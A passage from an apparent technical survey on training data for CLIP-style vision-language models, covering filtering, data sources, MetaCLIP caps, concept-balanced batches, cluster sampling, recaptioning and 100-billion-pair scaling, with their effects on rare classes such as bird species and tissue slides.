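Here $I$ is the image, $T$ is the caption and $\tilde{T}_j$ is the caption with phrase $j$ altered. A large average drop means that most phrases help match the caption to the image. Training on the half of the pairs with the largest drops raised accuracy on a test of relations by 1.9 points compared with training on the full dataset, and by 1.0 point compared with training on an equally large subset chosen by CLIP score.

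For rare subjects, this filter probably has the same weakness as the CLIP score. If the scoring model has learned little about the name *Lepus timidus*, replacing it with a nonsense word will hardly change the score, and the pair will rank low.

### Swapping the source

When CLIP appeared, it handled unusual pictures, such as sketches of ImageNet's objects, far better than earlier classifiers. Researchers measure this advantage as effective robustness. They take many ordinary ImageNet classifiers and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a classifier's accuracy on the unusual pictures from its accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds that prediction:

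$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{unusual}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

On ImageNetV2, a second set of test photographs collected in the same way as the first, typical classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy and CLIP lost 6, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 6 points.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its mix of pictures, captions in training, written prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. They trained a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same ImageNet photographs, the first with Flickr text and the second with class labels, and found them about equally robust. A model trained on 15 million Flickr photos without a text encoder, using only class names found in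 the captions, also did about as well as CLIP. They concluded that the mix of pictures explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness advantage, and that captions help only by making a varied mix easier to collect.

The best training data differs from test to test. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on up to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six sources: Flickr, LAION, Conceptual 12M, Wikipedia, Reddit and Shutterstock. Shutterstock gave the most robust models on sketches, while Reddit was best on objects photographed at unusual angles and in unusual places.

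Models trained on an equal mixture of Flickr and LAION pairs were less robust than models trained on the better source alone, even when the mixture contained twice as much data.

Effective robustness doesn't count gains in overall accuracy, however, and mixing sources can raise overall accuracy considerably. In Gadre and colleagues' tests at the 128-million scale, models trained separately on Conceptual 12M, Reddit and a LAION sample scored 24% to 27% on ImageNet, while a model trained on all three scored 37.6%. Adding a large general source may still lower a model's accuracy on an expert subject if it crowds out the image-text pairs on that subject.

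Data from a single supplier can also vary widely. When each model processed 1.28 billion pairs, counting repeats, a model trained on Shutterstock's photographs scored 48.5% on ImageNet and 30.4% on a group of usually harder variants that includes sketches and other artwork. A model trained on Shutterstock's vector drawings scored only 12.6% on ImageNet but 22.3% on the variants.

Data source also matters on tasks outside DataComp's 38 tests. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) compares how well models of the same design find the right grocery product. Those trained on filtered DataComp data did better than those trained on LAION-2B or OpenAI's data, and changing the data source helped more than doubling the model's size. Shops post many captioned pictures of groceries online, so this result may not carry over to beetles or tissue slides.

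Google researchers made a similar comparison with three training sets of 5 billion English pairs each, one selected by a CLIP model, one selected by another classifier and one drawn from raw data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that the CLIP selection did best on tests centred on Western countries, and that filtering can introduce unintended bias.

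### Training without a visual style

The most direct way to find out what a kind of picture contributes is to remove it and train again. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did this with drawings, paintings and other renditions. They trained classifiers on 19,000 hand-labelled LAION pictures to separate renditions from natural images, which are mostly photographs. They accepted the classifiers' labels only when confidence was high enough that about 98% were correct. From 200 million image-text pairs they extracted 57 million with natural images and 16 million with renditions, and they removed wrongly sorted pictures from the test sets.

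All the models in this table trained on 57 million pairs:

| Training set | Tests of natural images | Tests of renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on them, although its training data presumably included photographs of most of the same objects. Training on more photographs didn't close the gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million pairs, accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at about 0.4 times that of a model trained on an equally large random sample.

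However, a modest number of renditions was enough to do nearly as well. The random sample contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions, or about 4.5 to 8 million, and the model trained on it scored only about a point below the model trained on 13 million. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. If expert images behave the same way, a small collection could help a lot when a model has already trained on billions of general pairs.

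The result also changes how to interpret the group's 2023 experiment, in which CLIP still did well after they deleted the LAION pictures most similar to the test images. At least 6.4% of the remaining training pictures, more than 11 million, were renditions.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the mix more finely. They started with captioned photographs and added pictures in other styles, such as clip art, paintings and sketches. They then tested the models on sketches of a fixed set of objects:

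| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects that are possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on varied styles recovered a little under half of the difference between the first and last rows. Surprisingly, adding sketches made the model slightly worse at sketches, as the third row shows. Kempf and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut. If it has trained on sketches of cats but never of dogs, it may treat any sketch as a cat. Sketches of objects outside the test did not cause this problem, and accuracy rose by almost 9 points.

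An incomplete expert collection could do the same harm. If a hospital contributes slides of five tumour types and the test offers fifty as possible answers, a model trained on those slides might label every slide as one of the five. Kempf and colleagues tested only everyday objects in different styles, but the risk seems greatest in fields where almost every picture of a certain kind comes from one collection.

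## Can the rare pairs already collected be used better?

A developer can change how often a model trains on the rare image-text pairs already collected, go back to those pairs after training, or rewrite their captions. Such changes have raised accuracy on bird species by as much as 14 points, but the gains on satellite and tissue images have been small or absent.

### MetaCLIP caps the common words

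OpenAI released neither the data nor the code behind its cap of 20,000 pairs per search term. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, rebuilt the method at Meta as MetaCLIP. They searched English captions from Common Crawl for 500,000 terms, compiled using OpenAI's recipe. About half of the pairs matched at least one term, which left 1.6 billion pairs with 5.6 billion matches, an average of 3.5 per caption.

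The matches were spread very unevenly across the entries. About 114,000 entries matched nothing, while 16,000 entries had more than 20,000 matches each and together made up about 95% of the total. The most frequent entry was "of", with 120 million matches, and "photo" had 54 million.

MetaCLIP then thins out the common entries. An entry $e$ with $N_e$ matches selects each of its pairs with probability $p_e = \min(1,\ 20{,}000/N_e)$, and a pair stays in the dataset if at least one of its entries selects it:

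$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_{e}(1 - p_e)$$

Suppose one entry has 2,000,000 matches and another has 40. Each of the common entry's pairs is kept with probability 0.01, which leaves about 20,000, while the rare entry keeps all 40. The ratio between them falls from 50,000:1 to 500:1, but the rare entry has no more pictures than before. Parashar and colleagues found that over half of MetaCLIP's entries have fewer than 50 pairs, so most of the list gains no pictures either.

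Capping gives the rare pairs more use. Xu and colleagues trained every model on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, so a model trained on each pair 8 times with the full pool of 1.6 billion and 32 times with the 400 million that remained after capping.

The cap is also less strict than the example suggests. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 captions with the word "photo" remain, but MetaCLIP also keeps every "photo" caption that contains a rare entry, so the actual number is much higher. The ratio after balancing is probably well above 500:1 for the most common words.

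This rule works well for a rare name only if the name is on the list. MetaCLIP has no minimum caption length, so it keeps a photograph whose whole caption is "night snake", which ALIGN's and DataComp's length rules would discard. But suppose a caption reads "*Cassida viridis*, beetle on leaf" and the list has no entry for the Latin name. If "beetle" has 200,000 matches and "leaf" 400,000, the pair has a 0.10 probability of being selected through "beetle" and 0.05 through "leaf", and "on" is too common to add anything. The chance of keeping the pair is $1 - 0.90 \times 0.95$, or about 15%, the same as if the caption hadn't named the species.

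Xu and colleagues measured each step separately with the same small model (ViT-B/32) and the same amount of training:

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pairs | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| English captions only | 400 million | 57.4% |
| Captions that match an entry, no cap | 400 million | 60.8% |
| Captions that match an entry, cap of 20,000 | 400 million | 65.5% |

Capping alone added 4.7 points. Training on all 1.6 billion matched pairs gave 61.9%, so the extra 1.2 billion pairs, nearly all of them about common things, made the model worse. Caps of 15,000 and 35,000 did about as well as 20,000.

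MetaCLIP also does better on rare classes. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* reports that on Let It Wag!, the test of 290 rare classes, a mid-sized MetaCLIP model (ViT-B/16) scores 46.5%, against 39.1% for one trained on LAION-400M and 37.9% for OpenAI's. All three models trained on about 400 million pairs. OpenAI also used a cap, so the cap can't explain all of MetaCLIP's lead over OpenAI's model. The two groups' data sources probably differ too.

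A higher cap shifts the balance back toward common subjects. From a pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs, Xu and colleagues made two datasets, one of 1 billion pairs with a cap of 20,000 and one of 2.5 billion with a cap of 170,000. ViT-L/14 models given equal training on each had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 79.0% and 79.2%. The model trained with the lower cap was more accurate on birds (83.1% against 80.1%) and flowers (84.7% against 81.8%), and the other was more accurate on cars (88.7% against 86.5%).

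MetaCLIP does all of this without a trained model. In *MetaCLIP*, a 2026 talk, Yih, one of the method's later developers, gives that as the main reason to prefer it to LAION's approach, which needs a good model to get the data for training a good model. The drawback is that MetaCLIP never checks whether the caption fits the picture.

### MetaCLIP 2 and one cap per language

The original MetaCLIP discarded captions in languages other than English. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the list of entries to more than 300 languages. It keeps a separate list for each language because the same string can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" means "with" in German but usually refers to a university in English.

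They also needed a separate cap for each language, since a cap that suits English does nothing in a language with few pages. They set each cap so that the entries at or below it hold about 6% of that language's matches, as in the English data. Suppose a language has six entries with 10, 20, 30, 40, 900 and 1,000 matches. The four rarest hold 5% of the 2,000 matches, the closest possible share to 6%, so the cap is 40. After capping, the two common entries hold 44% of the matches. The English cap of 170,000 would have cut nothing, leaving them with 95%.

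Adding other languages lowered ImageNet accuracy, and giving each language its own cap recovered part of the loss. Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) reports that a small model scored 67.5% with English captions only, 61.1% with all languages under a single cap, and 64.7% with a cap for each language. Only a much larger model, ViT-H/14, did better on ImageNet with all languages than with English alone (81.3% to 80.4%), and only after 2.3 times as much training.

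The largest gain was on landmarks, where the ViT-H/14 model's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 65.8% without extra training and to 69.0% with it. Most of this gain came from new pictures, since MetaCLIP 2 adds billions of pairs that the English version threw away. Accuracy on Dollar Street's household items barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.9%.

### Balancing every batch

A dataset can be fairly balanced as a whole and still produce batches full of the same few things. Ghosh and colleagues therefore balance each batch while the model trains. They first labelled the 128 million pairs of DataConcept, their sample of CommonPool, in three steps:

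1. They merged the 4,029 concepts of Udandarao and colleagues with the class lists of several other datasets, which gave 19,261 concepts.
2. The image tagger RAM++ proposed concepts for each picture, and they kept those with a confidence of at least 0.75.
3. The detector GroundingDINO had to find each proposed concept in the picture and draw a box around it.

The detections are as lopsided as earlier counts would suggest. The detector found "man" 20,974,722 times, while Ghosh and colleagues report a median of 489 detections per concept. About 7,000 of the 19,261 concepts were never detected. They attribute this partly to their strict thresholds, which leave extremely rare concepts underrepresented in the labels. This limits the method for the rare subjects that need it most, because a leafhopper that RAM++ can't name is counted only as an insect or not at all.

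In training, their method, Concept-Aware Batch Sampling, loads 20,480 random pairs at a time and selects 4,096 of them for the batch. It picks one pair after another, each time taking the pair $i$ with the highest gain:

$$h(i) = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c \in C_i} \begin{cases} \dfrac{t_c - n_c}{t_c} + \dfrac{1}{F_c} & \text{if } n_c < t_c \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of concepts in the picture, $F_c$ is how often concept $c$ occurs among the 20,480 loaded pairs, $n_c$ is how many times it already appears in the batch, and $t_c$ is the most times it may appear there. The first term is large when the batch is still short of a concept, and the second is large when the concept is scarce among the loaded pairs.

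Suppose 2,000 of the loaded pictures show a man and one shows a night snake, the limit for each concept is 20, and the batch already has 15 men. Another picture of a man has a gain of $5/20 + 1/2{,}000 \approx 0.25$. The picture of the night snake has a gain of $20/20 + 1/1 = 2$, the highest possible, so the method would have picked it near the start. If a man were holding the snake, the picture's gain would be the average of the two, about 1.13. Once the batch has 20 men, the method excludes every remaining picture that contains a man.

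In an example that Ghosh and colleagues give, a batch balanced this way contains 3,234 different concepts and a random one 1,945. Results for a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32), after training on 128 million pairs counting repeats, were:

| Batches | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Average of all classification tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.3% | 5.1% | 28.2% |
| Filled with look-alikes (GRIT-VLP) | 17.6% | 6.3% | 27.5% |
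| Random, from a capped set made beforehand, as in MetaCLIP | 18.2% | 5.3% | 26.9% |
| Balanced one by one | 21.9% | 7.5% | 30.7% |
| Random, after keeping the top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% | 10.7% | 35.7% |
| Balanced one by one, after the same filter | 30.1% | 12.7% | 37.8% |

Random batches seldom contain both a night snake and a king snake, so the look-alike method puts image-text pairs with similar vectors in the same batch, where the model has to tell them apart. This raised accuracy on the rare classes by about a point, but it didn't help SigLIP, the other kind of model trained (5.0% against 5.2%).

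MetaCLIP's cap appeared weak in a test that put it at a disadvantage. Ghosh and colleagues capped each detected concept at 70,000 pairs, which left 25.6 million pairs, and trained the model on those same pairs five times. Their own method also uses only a fifth of the original pairs on each pass, but it makes a new selection each time, so the model trains on a greater variety of common pictures.

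The filter had a larger effect than any kind of sampling. Keeping only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 5.1% to 10.7%. So a CLIP filter can help with rare classes on balance, even if it also discards correct pairs about them. The classes in that test have ordinary English names, and the OpenAI CLIP model used for scoring had learned many of them at least roughly. It is less likely to have learned to match a tissue slide with the diagnosis in its caption, so the filter is more likely to discard that pair.

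All these models are weak, since 7.5% accuracy on rare classes is still low. Balanced batches kept most of their advantage in a run ten times as long. Ghosh and colleagues have not tested the method at the scale of current commercial models, and they note that labelling the concepts is expensive.

The right mix also depends on the task. For retrieval, where the test pictures show busy scenes, they filled batches with the pictures with the most objects. This raised the Flickr30k retrieval score from 16.2% to 21.9%.

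*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an open project that trains assistants to answer questions about pictures, takes a related approach. Its developers compare each image's vector with the vectors of a list of concept names, assign the image the closest few concepts, and then sample images, giving less weight to those whose concepts are more common. This produced a balanced set of 85 million images. The method works without captions that name the concept, but it relies on the encoder to place each picture near the right name, and that step fails for the subjects CLIP knows least.

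### Sampling from clusters of similar pictures

The developers of DynamiCS, the method in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling*, do without names altogether. They compute a vector for every picture with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, and sort the pictures into 50,000 clusters of similar ones. Some clusters in DataComp have more than a million pictures and others fewer than a thousand. If cluster $i$ has $c_i$ pictures, the model trains on this many from it in each pass:

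$$S_i = \frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}} \cdot T$$

$T$ is the total for the pass, which the developers set to half the dataset. Clusters keep their natural proportions when $\alpha = 1$ and get equal shares when $\alpha = 0$. The developers chose $\alpha = 0.2$. The quotas for two clusters with 2,000,000 and 40 pictures would then have a ratio of $50{,}000^{0.2}$, or about 9:1, whereas a cap of 20,000 pictures per cluster would leave a ratio of 500:1. When a cluster's quota exceeds its size, the method repeats pictures from that cluster. It also draws a new random selection on every pass.

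They tried several values of $\alpha$ in short training runs on a filtered part of DataComp:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal shares) | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 1 (natural mix) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 (large clusters favoured) | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Gadre and colleagues had found the opposite with equal shares, perhaps because they let a single pair recur up to 100 times. A cluster usually holds many pictures, so filling its quota takes fewer repeats, and Concept-Aware Batch Sampling limits each pair to five repeats. The DynamiCS developers also filtered their data first, which left fewer bad pairs to repeat.

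In longer runs with a mid-sized model (ViT-B/16), DynamiCS was more accurate than random selection on Let It Wag!, scoring 42.1% against 31.9% when trained on LAION-400M and 46.5% against 35.5% when trained on the filtered part of DataComp. ImageNet accuracy rose by about 5 points with both datasets. Most of the gain on the rare classes came from changing the clusters' shares. On the DataComp data, doing this once, with a fixed selection, gave 43.7%, and drawing a new selection on every pass added the remaining 2.8 points.

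The quality of the clusters depends on how well DINOv2 measures similarity between images. If DINOv2 places tissue slides in their own small cluster, the model trains on them more often, but if DINOv2 groups them with patterned fabric, the method treats them as fabric and may remove them.

### Which subjects gain from rebalancing

MetaCLIP and DynamiCS show the same pattern in their scores on separate tests, although MetaCLIP uses words and DynamiCS uses pictures. The MetaCLIP columns compare the whole matched pool with the capped set, and the DynamiCS columns compare a random half of the filtered DataComp data with cluster sampling.

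| Test | MetaCLIP, no cap | MetaCLIP, cap | Random half | DynamiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Bird species | 50.8% | 63.4% | 50.7% | 65.2% |
| Flowers | 64.5% | 68.5% | 70.6% | 75.9% |
| Aircraft models | 19.9% | 26.8% | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| Car models | 77.0% | 70.7% | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Satellite land use (EuroSAT) | 55.2% | 52.6% | 47.3% | 45.8% |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 58.2% | 64.2% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
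| Tumour in lymph-node tissue (chance 50%) | 51.0% | 55.5% | 57.7% | 61.6% |

Scores on birds rose by 13 to 14 points, but scores on cars fell by 6 to 9, so the unbalanced data is better for identifying cars. Both methods cut the number of car photographs because web pages contain so many with captions, and this removed some of the detail that separates one car model from another.

Scores on the expert tests changed little or inconsistently. EuroSAT fell slightly with both methods, and aerial scenes rose with both. The apparent gains in the tumour scores are unstable. When the DynamiCS developers trained for twice as long, the score dropped to 42.1%, worse than guessing, and after another doubling it was 56.5%. The expert tests probably didn't improve consistently because few captions in either dataset name a tumour or a Sentinel-2 land class. Birds differ because their pictures and names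 are in the data and are only outnumbered.

### Retrieving rare pairs after training

Parashar and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a perfectly balanced dataset, partly because entries overlap and partly because one caption can mention several things. Pairs collected for "keyboard", for example, also bring in mice and computers. The researchers advise dealing with the imbalance afterwards, and their method, REAL, changes only how an existing CLIP model classifies.

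The less demanding version is the change of names described earlier, such as "ATM" in place of "cash machine". The synonyms come from ChatGPT, and some may also fit another class. It suggests "big cat" for the tiger, for example, but ImageNet also has a class for tabby cats. Parashar and colleagues therefore run each synonym through the model's text encoder and drop it if its vector is closer to another class than to its own.

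The stronger version goes back to the training data:

1. Find every LAION caption that contains any synonym of a class. Searching for all 1,000 ImageNet classes took five hours and needed only the text, not the images.
2. Rank the captions by how close their vectors are to the average vector of the synonyms.
3. Download the same number of top-ranked images for each class, for example 500.
4. Train a linear classifier on the frozen model's vectors for these images and for the class names.
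5. Add its weights $W$ to those of the zero-shot classifier, $W_{zs}$, to get the final classifier $\bar{W} = W + W_{zs}$.

REAL outperformed REACT, the best earlier method of this kind, which fine-tunes the model on retrieved pairs. REAL also needed 400 times less storage and 10,000 times less training time.

Retrieval helps because a classifier can start from pictures as well as a name. Bensaid and colleagues estimate that a class name helps CLIP about as much as four labelled pictures. By that estimate, if a search finds 40 usable pictures of night snakes, their average should count ten times as much as the name. This assumes that the pictures do show night snakes, but REAL ranks captions without checking the images, so a picture with a perfect caption may still show something else.

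The method can't find 500 pictures of a subject that has only 40, so the rarest classes are still underrepresented in the balanced set. It also needs a list of classes in advance, and someone has to repeat the procedure for each new list. It doesn't change the image encoder, so if the encoder gives night snakes and king snakes nearly the same vectors, a new linear classifier can do little to separate them.

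### New captions help common subjects more

Much web text gives little information about its picture, so many developers have a model write a new caption. Ghosh and colleagues recaptioned all of DataConcept with Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, which raised the median length from 6 words to about 34. In a sample of a million pairs, 3.9% of the concepts detected in the pictures appeared word for word in the original text, after translation into English, compared with 51.2% in the new captions. The second figure is slightly inflated because the prompt included the list of detected concepts.

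Recaptioning raised ImageNet accuracy about as much as balancing did for CLIP, and more for SigLIP, but it did less for the rare classes:

| Captions | Batches | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, Let It Wag! | SigLIP, ImageNet | SigLIP, Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 17.3% | 5.1% | 17.2% | 5.2% |
| Original | Balanced | 21.9% | 7.5% | 24.1% | 7.0% |
| Model-written | Random | 21.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | 6.6% |
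| Model-written | Balanced | 26.7% | 7.1% | 34.7% | 7.6% |

Scores on the rare classes are so low that a gain of one point matters, so relative gains are a fairer comparison. New captions and balancing each raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about a quarter, but on Let It Wag! new captions raised it by about a sixth and balancing by nearly a half. For SigLIP, new captions raised accuracy by two thirds on ImageNet and a quarter on Let It Wag!. New captions helped most on retrieval, where the test captions are full descriptions. On COCO, they raised CLIP's score from 9.7% to 24.0%.

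### How a captioner loses a name

A captioner can replace a specific name with a general one because it is cautious. Suppose it gives a picture a 30% chance of being a night snake, 25% of being a gopher snake and 20% of being a rat snake, with the rest spread over other snakes. Any species it names will probably be wrong, so a captioner trained to avoid mistakes will write something accurate but general, such as "a spotted brown snake on a rock".

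But the caption used for training no longer contains the only word that distinguished this picture from those of other snakes. If pictures of the king snakes get the same description, the contrastive loss does little to train the image encoder to tell the two kinds apart. The captioner's gaps in knowledge, like those of GPT-4V and LLaVA on the night snake, thus carry over into the new dataset, much as a CLIP filter's do.

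The obvious remedy is to show the captioner the original text. Ghosh and colleagues did this, asking for a short caption that included relevant details from the alt-text and the detected concepts. They also found that the model leaves out low-quality alt-text, as they wanted. This could backfire for expert subjects, because "IDC, H&E, 20x" looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know that it means invasive ductal carcinoma, a stain and a magnification.

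Another approach is to reword the text without involving the picture. LaCLIP, a variant of CLIP, trains on captions that a language model has rephrased. The comparison in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling* sets it beside HQ-CLIP, whose training captions are long descriptions written by a vision-language model. All four models are the same size (ViT-B/16):

| Training text | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
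| LAION-400M, original (OpenCLIP) | 67.1% | 39.1% |
| LAION-400M, reworded by a language model (LaCLIP) | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Filtered DataComp, original | 68.7% | 42.4% |
| Filtered DataComp, long model-written captions (HQ-CLIP) | 70.6% | 38.2% |

Rewording raised accuracy on the rare classes by 9 points. A language model that rephrases "night snake near Tucson" doesn't have to identify the animal from the image, so it will probably keep the name, and the text encoder is then trained on that name in more than one sentence. HQ-CLIP, which was trained on long written captions, did better on ImageNet than the model trained on the original text, but 4 points worse on the rare classes. The comparison is rough because HQ-CLIP was trained on 2.5 times as many pairs and at a higher resolution, but the extra training should have helped it on the rare classes too.

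Meta's captioner, Altogether, also starts from the web text. Its paper's title describes the method as "re-aligning alt-text", which means correcting the existing text to fit the image. Yih lists Altogether as the next step after MetaCLIP.

None of these systems worked from text written by specialists. If a specialist wrote the original text, a captioner that keeps the names might turn a terse label into a useful sentence. But if the alt-text is "microscope image of pink and purple tissue", the captioner has to recognise a carcinoma from the picture alone, and a 7-billion-parameter model chosen partly for its speed is unlikely to do that.

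## Does a much larger crawl close the gap?

Rebalancing and recaptioning can't add pictures that nobody has collected, but a larger crawl might. Google DeepMind tested this by increasing its training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs. Scores improved on bird species and on languages with few web pages. They barely changed on ordinary benchmarks and showed no measurable gain on tissue slides.

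### Equal training on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* describes the experiment, which used WebLI-100B, a dataset gathered from public web pages, and random samples of 1% and 10% of it. The team removed harmful images, personal information and copies of test images, but did not filter by quality or language. The text for each picture included the page title as well as the alt-text, so a picture with useless alt-text could still have its subject named in the title.

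Every model trained on 100 billion pairs, counting repeats. It therefore went through the smallest set 100 times, the middle one ten times and the largest once, so the experiment compares the variety of the data and not the amount of training. The team trained SigLIP models in three sizes. These are the error rates for the largest, ViT-H/14:

| Test (lower is better) | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
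|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding a picture's caption (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Guessing a household photo's country (Dollar Street), ten-shot | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Bird species, ten-shot | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Tissue types (colorectal histology), ten-shot | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% |

The ten-shot tests, which use ten labelled pictures per class, measure only the image encoder. The last tenfold increase, from 10 to 100 billion, cut errors by 2.8 points on birds, 0.7 on ImageNet and 0.3 on tissue. The change was not statistically significant across the standard benchmarks as a whole (p = 0.9), but it was across the tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002).

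The gain on birds appeared only in the largest model. The smallest model got about 54% of the birds wrong with every dataset, and the middle one got 44% to 45% wrong. The team doubts that model size limited the results, because scores on the cultural tests improved anyway, but the bird results suggest that a small model can't make use of the extra species.

More data also did not fix some known faults. In the largest model, the gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street was 33.0 points with 10 billion pairs and 32.1 with 100 billion.

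### A gap that appears too early

The country-guessing result is the study's most striking gain, but much of it probably doesn't come from the size of the dataset. If the 10-billion set is a random tenth of the 100-billion set, a model that has trained on only 3 billion pairs from either one has had the same kind of data, without repeats. The scores should match at that point. The larger set should pull ahead only after 10 billion pairs, when the smaller one starts to repeat. The team's intermediate results for the largest model allow a check (these are accuracies, so higher is better):

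| Test | Dataset | After 3 billion pairs | After 10 billion | After 33 billion | After 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 billion | 65.5% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | 100 billion | 66.0% | 70.5% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Finding a picture's Telugu caption | 10 billion | 7.9% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 26.9% |
| Finding a picture's Telugu caption | 100 billion | 7.5% | 17.5% | 27.4% | 34.7% |
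| Guessing the country | 10 billion | 29.4% | 37.2% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Guessing the country | 100 billion | 35.2% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 46.3% |

On Telugu, the gap opens once repeats begin, as expected. On country guessing, it was already 5.8 points after 3 billion pairs and was 5.4 at the end, and the smallest model shows the same pattern. Perhaps the two sets differed in some way that random sampling should have prevented. The gap did grow in the middle-sized model, from 2.4 points to 5.8, so some of the gain may be real, but Telugu is the safer evidence that a larger crawl helps.

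The table also shows that longer training raised the ImageNet score more than new data did. Training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion added 4.0 points, even when the extra pairs were repeats from the smaller set.

### Tissue slides

The study's only pathology test is to identify the type of tissue in small patches of colorectal slides. When the team changed the mix of languages in the 100-billion set, the middle model's error on this test rose from 22.6% to 28.0%, although Telugu and Swahili captions should not affect how well it recognizes tissue. The test is too noisy to detect a gain of one or two points, but it could have detected a large gain, and there was none.

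A larger model didn't help much on tissue either. With 100 billion pairs, going from the smallest model to the largest cut the error on birds from 53.9% to 36.3%, but on tissue only from 27.0% to 25.9%.

The team also estimated what unlimited training would do, by fitting a curve to each model's error $f$ after training on $x$ pairs:

$$f(x) = \alpha x^{-c} + \varepsilon$$

The error falls towards a floor $\varepsilon$, and the distance to the floor halves each time training grows by a factor of $2^{1/c}$. For tissue, the largest model's floors are 19.7%, 17.9% and 20.7% with 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs, so the fit predicts no advantage for the larger crawl. With 100 billion pairs, $c$ is 0.15 for tissue and 0.47 for birds, so halving the distance takes about 100 times as much training for tissue and about four times as much for birds. Each fit uses at most nine points, so these figures are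 rough.

The contrast is probably because people often post and name pictures of birds but seldom tissue slides, though one test can't establish that. A ten-shot test also can't show whether the text encoder learned more diagnoses, because the test doesn't use their names.

The evidence on satellite images is even weaker. The team built assistants on the middle-sized encoders and tuned them to answer questions about satellite and aerial pictures. Average accuracy was between 91.8% and 92.3% with all three datasets, but the tuning may have hidden differences between the encoders.

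### Choosing 5 billion pairs instead

The team's comparison of filtered and random English sets of 5 billion pairs also covered birds and tissue. These are the error rates of the middle-sized model after training on 30 billion pairs, counting repeats:

| Test (lower is better) | Random English pairs | Selected by CLIP score | Selected by the team's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
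| Bird species | 27.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Tissue types | 25.3% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| Guessing the country | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Landmarks | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |

Filtering by CLIP score cut the error on birds by 5.4 points but raised the error on country guessing by 10.3 points. Its advantage on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 points after 1 billion training pairs to 0.4 after 30 billion.

The model trained on the random English sample (first column) got 27.4% of the birds wrong. A model of the same size trained on the full crawl of 100 billion pairs, in every language, got 44.3% wrong, despite having twenty times the data and training for more than three times as long. The runs may have differed in other settings, but limiting the data to English seems to have helped far more with these birds than adding 95 billion pairs. The full crawl was better at guessing the country (58.3%) and about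 equal on landmarks (45.7%).

Results from public models also suggest that both the size of a dataset and how it is selected matter. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs. One test pastes cars onto misleading backgrounds, such as a pickup truck on a city street, and scores each model on its worst combination of car and background. Models trained on more data tended to do better (a rank correlation of 0.41), while the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the score (0.05). Among models trained on about 2 billion pairs, those trained on a carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, and those trained on a dataset classed as unfiltered averaged 54.1%. The two groups contain different model designs, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the data.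 The test also uses common objects, so it shows little about rare ones.

### Low-resource languages

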